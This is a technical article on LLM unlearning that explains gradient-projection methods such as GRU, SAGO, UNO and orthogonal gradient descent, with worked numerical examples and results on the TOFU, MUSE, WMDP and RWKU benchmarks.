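# Gradient projection and Fisher-information regularisation in LLM unlearning

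## The unlearning problem and how an update harms retained knowledge

Machine unlearning removes chosen content from a trained model, such as a person's private details, a copyrighted novel or knowledge useful for building weapons. In a large language model (LLM), a neural network that predicts text piece by piece, unlearning is usually a short round of extra training that pushes the model away from the unwanted text. This training also tends to damage abilities the model should keep. Gradient projection and Fisher-information regularisation are two techniques for limiting this damage. Gradient projection removes the part of each change to the model that would raise its error on data it should keep. Fisher-information regularisation limits changes to the parameters, the network's adjustable numbers, that matter most for the model's performance on that data.

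### Forget set, retain set and the retrained model

The forget set contains the examples whose content the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples that represent everything it should keep. Ideally, unlearning produces the model that training without the forget set would have produced. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) formalises this ideal by defining a removal method as exact if, for every input, the changed model's outputs follow the same probability distribution as those of a model retrained from scratch on the remaining data. The definition compares distributions because training involves randomness, so even retraining twice on the same data produces different models.

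Retraining an LLM for every deletion request is too expensive to be practical (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *MUSE*), so LLM unlearning methods only approximate a retrained model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveyed gradient-based methods up to mid-2026 and found none that matched a retrained model.

The retain set is in principle all the training data outside the forget set, but in practice it is a small sample, which Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, call a proxy for the knowledge that unlearning should leave intact. The choice of sample matters a good deal because both projection and Fisher regularisation use it to determine what to protect. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, warn that any departure from the distribution of the full training data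 can affect the model's performance.

### What the model trains on when it forgets

Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the model gives low probability to the correct text. The gradient of the loss, g, has one entry for each parameter, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A plain training step multiplies the gradient by a small number called the learning rate, η, and subtracts the result from the parameters, θ. The change in the parameters is therefore Δθ = −η g.

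Unlearning needs a forget objective, a quantity that falls as the model forgets. Its gradient is the forget gradient, g_f, and a step along −g_f promotes forgetting. The retain gradient, g_r, is the gradient of the ordinary loss on the retain set. Four forget objectives are common in the literature.

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary loss on the forget set, so each step makes the forget text less likely. Because the ordinary loss has no upper limit, the objective has no natural stopping point.

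Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For unlearning, the better answer is a refusal such as "I don't know" and the worse one is the true answer from the forget set. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) found DPO unstable for unlearning and instead trained their model on the refusals with the ordinary loss.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps only the "worse" half of the pair. If r is the current model's probability for a forget text divided by the original model's, the NPO loss is −(2/β) log σ(−β log r), averaged over the forget set, where σ is the logistic function and β is a setting. The gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent gradient times 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This factor is 1 at the start, when r = 1, and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, the value Lee and colleagues used, the factor is about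 0.18 when the text is ten billion times less likely than at the start.

SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, drops the comparison with the original model. It uses the log-probability of the forget text divided by the text's length, together with a fixed margin. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as part of a software framework for comparing unlearning methods.

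Most methods combine the forget objective with a retain loss. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, write the usual joint objective as L_f + αL_r, where L_f is the forget objective, L_r the retain loss and α a weight that balances them. Adding a retain loss is itself a way to reduce collateral damage, so it competes with projection and Fisher regularisation. When the forget objective is gradient ascent, the combination is called gradient difference. Maini and colleagues found that it did better than gradient ascent alone, though every method they tried still weakened some of the model's other abilities.

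Some methods train far fewer parameters than the full model has. A low-rank adapter (LoRA), for example, freezes each original weight matrix W and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, which are the only parts that train. θ, Δθ and the gradients then refer to the adapter alone. Training fewer parameters does not by itself prevent damage. In *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024), models unlearned through adapters still lost much of their general ability when the forget objective relied on gradient ascent, and lost far less when the objective was changed.

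### The change in retain loss

How much does a given update hurt the retain set? Consider the straight line from the old parameters θ to the new ones θ + Δθ, and follow the retain loss L_r along it as a function of the fraction t of the distance covered. At the start, this function has slope g_r·Δθ, the sum over all parameters of retain gradient times change. The slope itself changes along the way, at an initial rate of ΔθᵀHΔθ. H is the Hessian of the retain loss, a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the gradient for parameter i changes as parameter j moves. A large number on the diagonal means that the loss curves steeply upwards as that parameter moves in either direction. Taylor's theorem joins slope and curvature:

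ΔL_r ≈ g_r·Δθ + ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ

For a plain forget step, Δθ = −η g_f, the formula becomes −η g_r·g_f + ½η² g_fᵀHg_f. The linear term is harmful when the two gradients point in opposing directions, because a step that promotes forgetting then also raises the retain loss. The curvature term can do harm even when the gradients are orthogonal.

Gradient projection removes the linear term in the expansion of the retain loss. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives a short proof that if the update has no component along the retain gradient g_r, the linear term is exactly zero and the remaining change is of order η², so the protection is first-order. Fisher regularisation limits the curvature term by penalising movement in directions where the retain loss curves steeply. It needs an approximation of the Hessian H, because the full matrix for a model with seven billion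 parameters would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. *SUV* (2025), a method for removing copyrighted text from LLMs, starts from the same expansion and uses both techniques.

A model with three parameters can illustrate the terms. Let the retain gradient be g_r = (0, 2, 0), the forget gradient be g_f = (3, −1, 3), and the retain Hessian be diagonal with entries 10, 1 and 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the plain forget step is Δθ = (−0.3, 0.1, −0.3).

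- The linear term is 2 × 0.1 = 0.20.
- The curvature term is ½(10 × 0.09 + 1 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.09), or about 0.46.
- The retain loss therefore rises by about 0.66.
- The forget objective changes by g_f·Δθ = −1.9 to first order.

The damage varies widely between parameters. The first and third parameters each contribute 0.9 to the fall in the forget objective, but moving the first raises the retain loss by 0.45, while moving the third raises it by 0.0045. The second parameter contributes only 0.1 to the fall and raises the retain loss by about 0.2, nearly all of it through the linear term.

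### Why the curvature term can dominate

Training moves a model towards a minimum of the average loss, where the average gradient is zero. A model already well trained on its retain data should therefore have a small average g_r, and so a small linear term. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses this reasoning for image generators, expecting the bound on the linear term to be small near such a minimum. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) notes that in the limiting case g_r = 0, the retain constraint becomes vacuous and projection leaves the forget gradient unchanged.

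The argument applies only to the average gradient. Two retain examples with gradients (4, 0, 0) and (−4, 0, 0) average to zero, but any small change to the first parameter raises the loss on one of them. The argument also holds only if the model has trained on the retain set for long enough, which is plausible after several passes over a small dataset but much less certain for a sample of general web text.

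*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) argues the opposite, that the curvature term is negligible in each step. For a gradient step on a retain example, the ratio of the curvature term to the linear term is at most half the learning rate times the largest Hessian eigenvalue (the steepest curvature in any direction). The paper cites evidence that this eigenvalue is typically below 200 for networks on standard image datasets such as CIFAR-10, so at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ the ratio would be at most 0.001. The argument's weak point is that it uses a step along the retain gradient, which has the largest possible linear term for its length, whereas a forget step may have almost none. In the three-parameter example, the curvature term is one-twentieth the size of the linear term for a retain step, but 2.3 times its size for a forget step at the same learning rate.

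*How Hard Can It Be?* also relies on recomputing the approximation at every iteration. This helps because the retain gradient after a step is roughly g_r + HΔθ, and recomputation picks up the change. In the example, the retain gradient moves from (0, 2, 0) to (−3, 2.1, −0.03). Its entry for the steep first parameter was zero before the step and is now the largest in magnitude, but the retain loss has already risen by then.

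The expansion is accurate only near the current parameters. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that the neglected higher-order terms dominate as the parameter change grows. A long unlearning run can therefore leave the region where two terms suffice, even if each step is small. The curvature term can also lower the loss instead of raising it. This cannot happen when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), but *GUARD* (2025) notes that the Hessian of an LLM commonly has both upward-curving and downward-curving directions.

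### Origins in continual learning

Gradient projection and Fisher-information regularisation both come from continual learning, the study of how a network can learn a new task without losing the old ones. Belieni and colleagues trace projection to orthogonal gradient descent (2020), which projects each new gradient away from stored gradients of earlier tasks, and to gradient projection memory (2021), which protects the inputs that earlier tasks send to each layer. Fisher-information regularisation comes from elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to parameters that matter to earlier tasks. In unlearning, the forget objective replaces the new task and the retain data replaces the old ones. The analogy is imperfect because a new task usually has a minimum at which the parameters settle, whereas gradient ascent can keep moving them for as long as training lasts. The forget set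 is also often close in subject to the knowledge being protected.

### Benchmarks and how to read their scores

Most of the measurements come from four benchmarks. TOFU, by Maini and colleagues, contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. A model first trains on all the pairs and then has to forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors. Because the authors are fictitious, the model could not have learned about them from other training data, and training a reference model on only the remaining authors takes little compute.

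TOFU's main measure of retained knowledge is model utility, where higher is better. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores, which come from applying three measures of answer quality to each of three sets of questions, about the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and world facts. A single low score reduces a harmonic mean much more than an ordinary average. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.48.

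Forget quality measures forgetting by comparing the distribution of the truth ratio in the unlearned model with that in the reference model. The truth ratio is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased right answer. The comparison gives a p-value, and a high p-value means that the test detects no difference between the two models. Dorna and colleagues define the truth ratio differently, with a high value meaning that the model still has the knowledge, so figures from the two versions are not interchangeable.

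In the first TOFU results, all four baseline methods performed poorly on the 1 per cent forget set, with none raising Llama-2-7B's forget quality above 0.01. On the 5 per cent set, gradient difference did the most damage to knowledge close to the forgotten content. Scores fell sharply on the other fictitious authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on world facts.

Many later papers report extraction strength, which is one minus the share of a text that the model needs to see before it completes the rest exactly. If the model needs five tokens (words or word fragments) of a 20-token answer, the score is 0.75. A well-unlearned model scores low on forget data and high on retain data. Dorna and colleagues tested 12 forgetting metrics on models known to have or lack the target knowledge, and checked whether the metrics held up after relearning and model compression. Extraction strength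 performed best overall. They also found that the ranking of unlearning methods depends heavily on the scoring rule. Gradient difference ranked last of eight methods when the total score included privacy and first when it did not, because it forgets so aggressively that the resulting model no longer behaves like the reference model.

MUSE, by Lee and colleagues, uses real text, with BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels in separate settings. Its verbatim memorisation and knowledge memorisation scores measure word overlap between the model's output and the true text or answer. Both should be low on the forget set, while knowledge memorisation should stay high on the retain set. For the novels, the retain set is a fan encyclopedia about the same books, so the benchmark checks for damage to knowledge closely related to the deleted text. A third score, privacy leakage, takes an attack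 that tries to detect whether the forget text was in the training data and compares its success on the unlearned model with its success on a retrained model. The ideal value is zero. A large negative value means too little forgetting, and a large positive value means too much, which also leaks information because an abnormally high loss on a text reveals that it was in the original training data.

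*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses multiple-choice questions to test hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. After unlearning, accuracy on these questions should fall while accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, should hold. Because there is no retrained model to compare with, *Position* (2026), a critique of how the field uses the word "unlearning", describes WMDP as a measure of capability suppression. The retain data also varies between papers. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses Wikipedia text, whereas *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) uses general biology papers and general computing passages from GitHub. These datasets yield different retain gradients, so two projection results on WMDP may reflect the protection of different knowledge.

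*K-Bench* (2026) objects that TOFU, MUSE and WMDP each observe the model through only one output channel, when knowledge may surface in others. RWKU, by Jin and colleagues, uses a wider range of probes. It targets 200 famous people whom ordinary LLMs already know, and its 13,131 forget probes include fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions and nine kinds of adversarial prompt. After unlearning, the model's answers should overlap little with the true answers on these probes, but heavily on 11,379 neighbour probes about closely related subjects. Jin and colleagues found that fill-in-the-blank and adversarial probes drew out knowledge that direct questions no longer did, and that forgetting a person tended to damage neighbouring knowledge too. RWKU supplies only the target's name and the original model, with no forget or retain text, so applying projection or a Fisher penalty there first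 requires deciding what the retain set should contain.

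## Projecting against a single retain gradient

The simplest form of gradient projection protects one direction, the average retain gradient g_r. Each training step runs as follows.

1. Compute the forget gradient g_f on a batch of forget examples and the retain gradient g_r on a batch of retain examples.
2. Take their inner product, g_f·g_r.
3. If it is zero or positive, keep g_f unchanged.
4. If it is negative, replace g_f with g̃ = g_f − (g_f·g_r / |g_r|²) g_r.
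5. Change the parameters by −η times the result.

To first order, the plain forget step changes the retain loss by −η g_r·g_f, so it raises the retain loss when the inner product is negative. The replacement g̃ is orthogonal to g_r, which makes the first-order change zero.

### Deriving the rule

The rule selects the vector g̃ closest to g_f that has a harmless (non-negative) inner product with g_r. This means g̃ minimises ½|g̃ − g_f|² subject to g̃·g_r ≥ 0. The allowed vectors fill the half of parameter space on one side of the plane perpendicular to g_r. If g_f is already in this half-space, the closest allowed vector is g_f itself. Otherwise it lies on the boundary plane. Setting the derivative of ½|g̃ − g_f|² − κ g̃·g_r with respect to g̃ to zero, where κ ≥ 0 is a Lagrange multiplier, gives g̃ = g_f + κg_r. On the boundary g̃·g_r = 0, so κ = −g_f·g_r / |g_r|², which is the formula in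 step 4.

Written this way, projection is similar to adding a retain loss. The joint objective L_f + αL_r has the gradient g_f + αg_r, where the weight α is fixed throughout training. Projection also adds a multiple of g_r, but it recomputes the weight at every step and adds only enough to cancel the first-order increase in the retain loss.

The projected step keeps only a fraction sin²φ of the original step's first-order progress on the forget objective, where φ is the angle between g_f and g_r. This fraction is close to one when the gradients are nearly perpendicular. When they point in exactly opposite directions, g̃ is zero and training stalls.

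In the three-parameter example, g_f = (3, −1, 3) and g_r = (0, 2, 0), so the inner product is −2 and κ is 0.5. The projected gradient is (3, −1, 3) + 0.5 × (0, 2, 0) = (3, 0, 3). At a learning rate of 0.1, projection reduces the linear harm from 0.20 to 0 and forget progress from 1.9 to 1.8. The retain loss still rises by about 0.45, compared with 0.66 for the plain step. It rises because the projected step moves the first parameter, along which the loss curves steeply, as far as the plain step does.

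Some methods project unconditionally, removing the component along g_r even when it would help retention. If the forget gradient in the example were (3, 1, 3), the plain step would lower the retain loss by 0.20 to first order while making forget progress of 1.9. Unconditional projection would again give (3, 0, 3), losing all of the retention benefit and 0.1 of the forget progress.

### From continual learning to unlearning

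*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced the half-space constraint for networks that learn tasks in sequence. The method, GEM, stores some examples of each past task and computes a separate gradient for each. The update must have a non-negative inner product with all of these gradients. If it does not, GEM solves a small optimisation problem to find the closest vector that does. Losses on old tasks should therefore not rise, though they may fall. This relies on the loss being roughly linear over a small step and on the stored examples representing the old tasks. Both assumptions carry over to unlearning, where the retain set replaces the stored examples.

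*Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) replaced the separate constraints with a single constraint on the average gradient. The resulting problem has the closed-form solution above, so it needs no optimisation routine. On a sequence of 20 image-classification tasks, training time fell from 5,238 seconds to 449, with similar average accuracy.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, applied the same formula to tasks that a network learns simultaneously. Their method, PCGrad, removes from each task's gradient the components that conflict with the other tasks' gradients. Gradients that do not conflict stay unchanged, so training on one task can still improve another. Yu and colleagues note that conflict alone is not harmful, since the sum of the gradients still lowers the combined loss. They expect trouble when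 gradients conflict, curvature is high and one gradient is much larger than the other. Gradient difference often produces this imbalance in size, because the gradient-ascent term tends to dominate the retain term.

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) criticises PCGrad for having no clear objective at each step and a convergence proof for only two tasks. These criticisms apply less to unlearning, which has just two tasks and usually projects only the forget gradient, g_f. This projection has a clear objective at each step, which is to stay as close as possible to g_f without raising the retain loss to first order.

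### GRU

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) brought the conditional rule to LLM unlearning with gradient rectified unlearning (*GRU*), which solves the constrained problem above at every step and works with any forget objective. SUV also uses this kind of projection.

GRU adds a moving average and a length cap to the projection because a small batch gives only a noisy estimate of g_r. At each step, it sets the average retain gradient to (1 − γ) times its old value plus γ times the new batch gradient, then projects against this average. A small γ averages over many batches, but the older gradients were computed at earlier parameter values. GRU also caps the length of the projected gradient at a threshold τ. Shorter steps reduce the curvature term, which grows with the square of the step length.

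Wang and colleagues prove that, for a small enough learning rate, GRU converges either to a local optimum of the forget objective or to a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed. The proof assumes that the forget objective has a lower bound, which the gradient ascent objective does not have. A second theorem gives conditions under which the retain loss is no higher after a GRU step than after a plain step. The curvature along the plain forget step must be at least sin²φ times the maximum curvature, which is demanding when the gradients are nearly perpendicular. The three-parameter example does not meet this condition, although projection still reduces the harm there. The theorem compares GRU only with the plain step, so the retain loss can still rise even when the conditions are met.

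The table shows retained ability without and with GRU. The TOFU column gives model utility for Llama-2-7B after unlearning 10 per cent of the authors, the WMDP column gives MMLU accuracy, and the MUSE column gives knowledge memorisation on the retain set.

| Forget objective | TOFU | WMDP | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.633 | 0.581 | 69.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 → 0.311 | 0.247 → 0.285 | 0.0 → 6.7 |
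| Gradient difference | 0.393 → 0.541 | 0.259 → 0.300 | 8.7 → 9.9 |
| NPO | 0.288 → 0.457 | 0.303 → 0.370 | 0.0 → 9.6 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.475 → 0.500 | 0.472 → 0.503 | 23.6 → 30.7 |

GRU helps in every row, but the benefit varies a lot. On TOFU, it prevents the complete collapse seen with gradient ascent alone. On WMDP, gradient ascent with GRU still leaves MMLU accuracy close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. On MUSE, even the best combination loses more than half of the retained knowledge. Projection removes the linear term for the estimated retain gradient, so the remaining damage must come from curvature, errors in the estimate, or knowledge that the retain set does not represent.

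GRU barely changes how strongly models forget on WMDP. For example, adding it to NPO with a retain loss changes accuracy from 0.271 to 0.264 on the biology questions and from 0.349 to 0.352 on the computer-security questions. On MUSE, every tested method reduces knowledge memorisation on the forget set to zero with or without GRU, whereas a retrained model scores 30.1, so these methods remove much more knowledge than retraining would.

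Forget quality on TOFU also improves, even though the method removes part of the forget gradient. For gradient ascent on the 5 per cent set, the logarithm of forget quality rises from −16.9 to −3.5, where 0 would be a perfect match with the reference model. This is probably because a collapsed model resembles the reference model poorly, so preventing collapse raises the score without any deeper forgetting.

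For a fairer comparison at equal retention, Wang and colleagues blended each unlearned model's parameters with the original ones until the smaller model, Phi-1.5, kept 95 per cent of its original utility. On the 5 per cent forget set, where the original model's log forget quality was −28.8, adding GRU raised the score from −28.1 to −18.8 for gradient ascent and from −25.0 to −14.0 for NPO. GRU therefore forgets more at equal utility, but the result is still far from the reference model.

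An ablation separates the effect of projection from that of the cap on gradient length. On the 5 per cent set with Llama-2-7B, gradient ascent with the cap alone still had a model utility of zero, while full GRU reached 0.51. Tightening the cap mainly improves retention but reduces forgetting. At the strictest setting, utility stayed at 0.633, but the model had barely forgotten anything.

Wang and colleagues identify the quality of the retain data as GRU's main weakness, and propose a variant, TRU, for cases with no retain data at all. TRU fine-tunes the model on a forget example and records the change in parameters. It then adjusts this change to limit the effect on the other forget examples, which stand in for a retain set, and subtracts it from the model to remove the example. On TOFU's 10 per cent set, Llama-2-7B had a utility of 0.47 after TRU, compared with 0.29 for NPO alone. The other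 forget examples are an awkward substitute in principle, because they are also due to be removed.

### SAGO

GRU uses the retain gradient only as a constraint. When the forget and retain gradients conflict, a GRU step leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order rather than lowering it. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) raises the same objection to GEM, arguing that it under-uses its stored examples by treating them only as constraints.

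Adding a retain loss to GRU's objective does not fully solve this. The gradient to project is then g_f + αg_r. If it still conflicts with g_r, projection removes everything along g_r, including the retain loss's contribution. Apart from the effects of the moving average, this gives the same result as projecting g_f alone. In the three-parameter example, this happens for every α below 0.5.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, treat retention as the main task and reverse the order, projecting the forget gradient before adding the retain gradient. With equal weights, the example gives (3, 0, 3) + (0, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 3). The linear term is now −0.40, so the retain loss rises by only 0.07 in total, and forget progress is 1.6.

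Their version of PCGrad also projects each module of the network separately, so a conflict in one module does not alter the update in another. If each module's projected gradient has a non-negative inner product with its retain gradient, the total is also non-negative, and the first-order protection still holds. With gradient ascent plus a retain loss on WMDP's biology set, module-wise projection left MMLU at 53.0 per cent, compared with 51.0 for projection over all parameters at once, and forgetting was similar. *CURE* (2026), a method for LLM-based recommendation systems, makes the related criticism that PCGrad ignores the functional structure of LLMs, and instead looks for the circuits in which the conflicts occur.

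Sign-align gradient optimisation (SAGO), the second method of Xiao and colleagues, compares the forget and retain gradients parameter by parameter. It uses the retain gradient's entry where the two have opposite signs and the forget gradient's entry everywhere else. No entry of the combined gradient can then oppose the retain gradient, whereas ordinary projection allows opposing entries as long as others offset them.

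This sign agreement is useful with optimisers such as AdamW, which Wang and colleagues used for GRU, because they rescale each parameter's gradient separately and can undo a projection. For example, (3, −1, −1) is perpendicular to a retain gradient of (1, 1, 2). If the optimiser makes all three entries equal in size, the update becomes proportional to (1, −1, −1), whose inner product with the retain gradient is −2. Positive rescaling cannot break sign agreement, but momentum can, because it mixes in earlier gradients.

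Xiao and colleagues tested both methods on Zephyr-7B, with Wikipedia text as the retain set, and tuned the settings to make forgetting as similar as possible. Each cell below gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where lower is better, followed by accuracy on MMLU. The original model scored 64.4 and 59.8 per cent.

| Objective with retain loss | Plain sum of gradients | Module-wise projection | SAGO |
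|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 / 25.1 | 24.5 / 53.0 | 26.0 / 54.1 |
| NPO | 30.5 / 38.2 | 32.9 / 55.4 | 30.0 / 56.0 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 / 26.7 | 28.7 / 56.4 | 28.2 / 57.4 |

Most of the gain comes from projection, and SAGO adds about one percentage point of MMLU. The plain sum did much less damage on the computer-security set, where MMLU was 55.6 per cent under gradient ascent. Projection raised it to 58.5 and SAGO to 59.7.

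SAGO's advantage was larger on RWKU, which tests knowledge close to the forgotten content. Xiao and colleagues built a retain set from Wikipedia articles about other people in the benchmark. With NPO, the model's answers about neighbouring subjects overlapped with the correct answers by 13.1 per cent for the plain sum, 28.4 for projection and 41.7 for SAGO. The original model scored 85.1, so even with SAGO the score fell by about half.

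Xiao and colleagues also claim that SAGO's combined gradient always aligns more closely with g_r than PCGrad's does when both tasks have equal weight. A counterexample refutes this. If g_r = (1, 1, 1) and g_f = (−0.3, 0.1, 0.1), PCGrad's combined gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with g_r, while SAGO's is (1, 0.1, 0.1), with a similarity of only 0.69. SAGO does worse here because it discards the retain gradient wherever the signs agree, even if the forget gradient is tiny. In practice, SAGO did align more closely on average over 100 training steps on WMDP's computer-security set, with a similarity of 0.57, compared with 0.52 for PCGrad and 0.42 for the plain sum.

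The MMLU gains from projection are far larger here than in the GRU experiments. For gradient ascent with a retain loss, projection over all parameters raises accuracy by about 26 points, compared with 4 points for GRU. Adding the retain gradient after the projection probably explains part of this gap, but the two groups also trained differently. For NPO with a retain loss and GRU, Xiao and colleagues report 42.1 per cent MMLU accuracy after biology unlearning, while Wang and colleagues report 50.3 per cent for the same method and model. Comparisons within either paper are therefore more reliable than comparisons between them.

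### A soft penalty instead of projection

*UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) replaces the hard constraint with a penalty. It minimises the retain loss plus β cos²φ, where φ is the angle between the forget and retain gradients and β sets the penalty's strength. This pushes the parameters towards a region where the two gradients are perpendicular, so that further training on retain data should not restore the forgotten content. The penalty's gradient involves the Hessians of both losses, so UNO uses curvature information that projection does not. Like unconditional projection, it has the drawback of penalising helpful alignment as much as harmful alignment.

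In a test on handwritten digits, UNO made a model forget a digit about 20 times faster than an earlier projection method did, even though each step took about three times as long. The experiments cover only image generators, namely two small variational autoencoders and a diffusion transformer with 675 million parameters. Whether the speed advantage carries over to LLMs is unknown.

### Where one averaged gradient fails

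The first problem is that batch gradients are noisy. If g_r is (0, 2, 0) but one batch gives (2, 2, 0), the inner product with the forget gradient (3, −1, 3) is +4. The rule therefore detects no conflict, and the plain step does its full linear harm of 0.20. More generally, random noise in a space of billions of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to both g_r and g_f. If a batch gradient equals g_r plus noise that is exactly perpendicular to both, projection removes only a share |g_r|² / (|g_r|² + |noise|²) of the linear harm. This share is half when the noise is as long as g_r, and a tenth when it is three times as long.

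The GRU results provide little evidence that averaging gradients over batches helps. On TOFU's 5 per cent set, gradient ascent with GRU kept a utility of 0.45 under the heaviest smoothing (γ = 0.01) and 0.58 under the lightest (γ = 0.99). NPO also did better with less smoothing, while the results for gradient difference hardly changed. Averaging should help by reducing noise, but the outdated gradients it includes may do more harm than the noise it removes. For WMDP, Wang and colleagues chose γ = 0.99, which makes the average almost identical to the latest batch gradient.

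A near-zero average gradient causes a different problem, because the component that projection removes depends on the direction of g_r, not its length. If g_r in the example shrank to (0, 0.002, 0), projection would still give up 0.1 of forget progress to prevent only 0.0002 of linear harm. Noise would also largely determine the measured direction of such a short gradient.

The retain gradient grows once unlearning begins to do damage. After the first projected step in the example, g_r is (−3, 2, −0.03). If g_f stays the same, the next projected gradient is about (0.44, 0.71, 2.97), so the second step hardly moves the steep first parameter. That step raises the retain loss by only about 0.02 and achieves forget progress of 0.95.

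Averaging can also hide conflicts between retain examples. The gradients (4, 0, 0) and (−4, 0, 0) average to zero, so projecting against their average leaves the forget step unchanged. If that step moves the first parameter by −0.3, it raises the loss on the second example by 1.2 to first order.

The closest measurement is from image tasks, where Chaudhry and colleagues compared GEM's separate constraints with a single averaged constraint. On the stored examples, accuracy on the worst-hit task fell by 0.05 with separate constraints and by 0.15 with the average. On new test images it fell by 0.14 and 0.15, so separate constraints gave little extra protection beyond the stored examples. They also interfere more with learning. As tasks accumulated, almost every GEM step violated at least one constraint. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) warns that many constraints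 can leave too few directions for a network to learn a new task well.

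## Projecting against a subspace of retain gradients

Projecting against the average of several retain gradients protects only the combined loss, so the loss on an individual retain example can still rise. Projecting against each gradient prevents this to first order. Suppose the retain gradient in the three-parameter example, (0, 2, 0), is the average of two examples' gradients, (4, 2, 0) and (−4, 2, 0). Projecting the forget gradient (3, −1, 3) against the average gives (3, 0, 3), as before, but at a learning rate of 0.1 this step raises the loss on the second example by 1.2 to first order. A vector perpendicular to both gradients must have zeros in its first two entries, so projecting against both gives (0, 0, 3), which changes neither loss to first order.

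Protecting the extra direction halves the forget progress, from 1.8 to 0.9. But it also reduces the curvature harm from about 0.45 to 0.0045, because that direction here is the steep first parameter.

All weighted sums of the protected gradients form a subspace. A step perpendicular to this subspace leaves every weighted average of the protected losses unchanged to first order. The protection therefore does not depend on how often users ask about each protected example.

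### Building the projector

Retain gradients are usually not perpendicular to each other, so the method first converts them into an orthonormal basis, a set of mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace. The Gram–Schmidt procedure builds this basis one gradient at a time.

1. Scale the first gradient to length one.
2. Take the next gradient and subtract its components along the basis vectors found so far.
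3. If anything remains, scale it to length one and add it to the basis.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining gradients.

If the basis vectors q₁, …, q_k are the columns of a matrix Q, the projected gradient is

g̃ = g_f − Σᵢ (qᵢ·g_f) qᵢ = (I − QQᵀ) g_f

Subtracting the component along each raw gradient separately is correct only if the stored gradients are perpendicular to each other. In the example they are not, and the result would be (−1.8, −0.6, 3). Its inner product with (4, 2, 0) is −8.4, so the step would raise the first example's loss by 0.84. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) writes the projection in this form.

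According to the same paper, memory and computation per update both grow in proportion to the number of stored gradients times the number of parameters. For a model with seven billion parameters, one stored gradient takes 14 GB at two bytes per number, and 32 take 448 GB. For an adapter with ten million parameters, 32 take 0.64 GB.

Each protected direction can also reduce forgetting. The first-order progress of a projected step is η(|g_f|² − Σᵢ (qᵢ·g_f)²), so every basis vector subtracts the square of its overlap with the forget gradient. Directions unrelated to the forget gradient subtract almost nothing, because k random directions among d parameters remove on average only k/d of the unprojected progress. The reduction is large when retain examples closely resemble forget examples. If g_f lies within the protected subspace, the projected step is zero.

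Like unconditional projection against a single gradient, subspace projection removes any improvement in the retain losses that the forget step would have brought.

### Orthogonal gradient descent

*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the technique for networks that no longer have access to data from earlier tasks. After each task, orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) stores a set of gradients, then removes from every later update the component that lies in their span. In experiments on handwritten digits, Farajtabar and colleagues stored 200 gradients per task and found that storing more gave diminishing returns.

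OGD stores gradients of the network's outputs rather than its loss. For a classifier, the loss gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits, the raw scores for each class. Each weight is the difference between the predicted and correct probability for that class. When the network has learned an example well, these weights are close to zero, and so is the loss gradient, even though some updates would still change the answer. The logit gradients do not vanish, so OGD avoids the near-zero retain gradients that make projection less effective near a minimum.

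Protecting every logit would require one direction per class for each example, so Farajtabar and colleagues protected only the logit of the correct class. This is harder to apply to an LLM, which has a logit for every vocabulary entry at every position in the text.

Constraining more gradient directions did not always preserve more accuracy. After a network had learned five versions of the digit task with shuffled pixels, its accuracy on the first version was 79.5 per cent with OGD, 85.5 per cent with A-GEM, which constrains only one averaged gradient, and 60.6 per cent with ordinary training. On the second version, OGD was slightly more accurate than A-GEM, at 88.9 per cent compared with 87.0 per cent.

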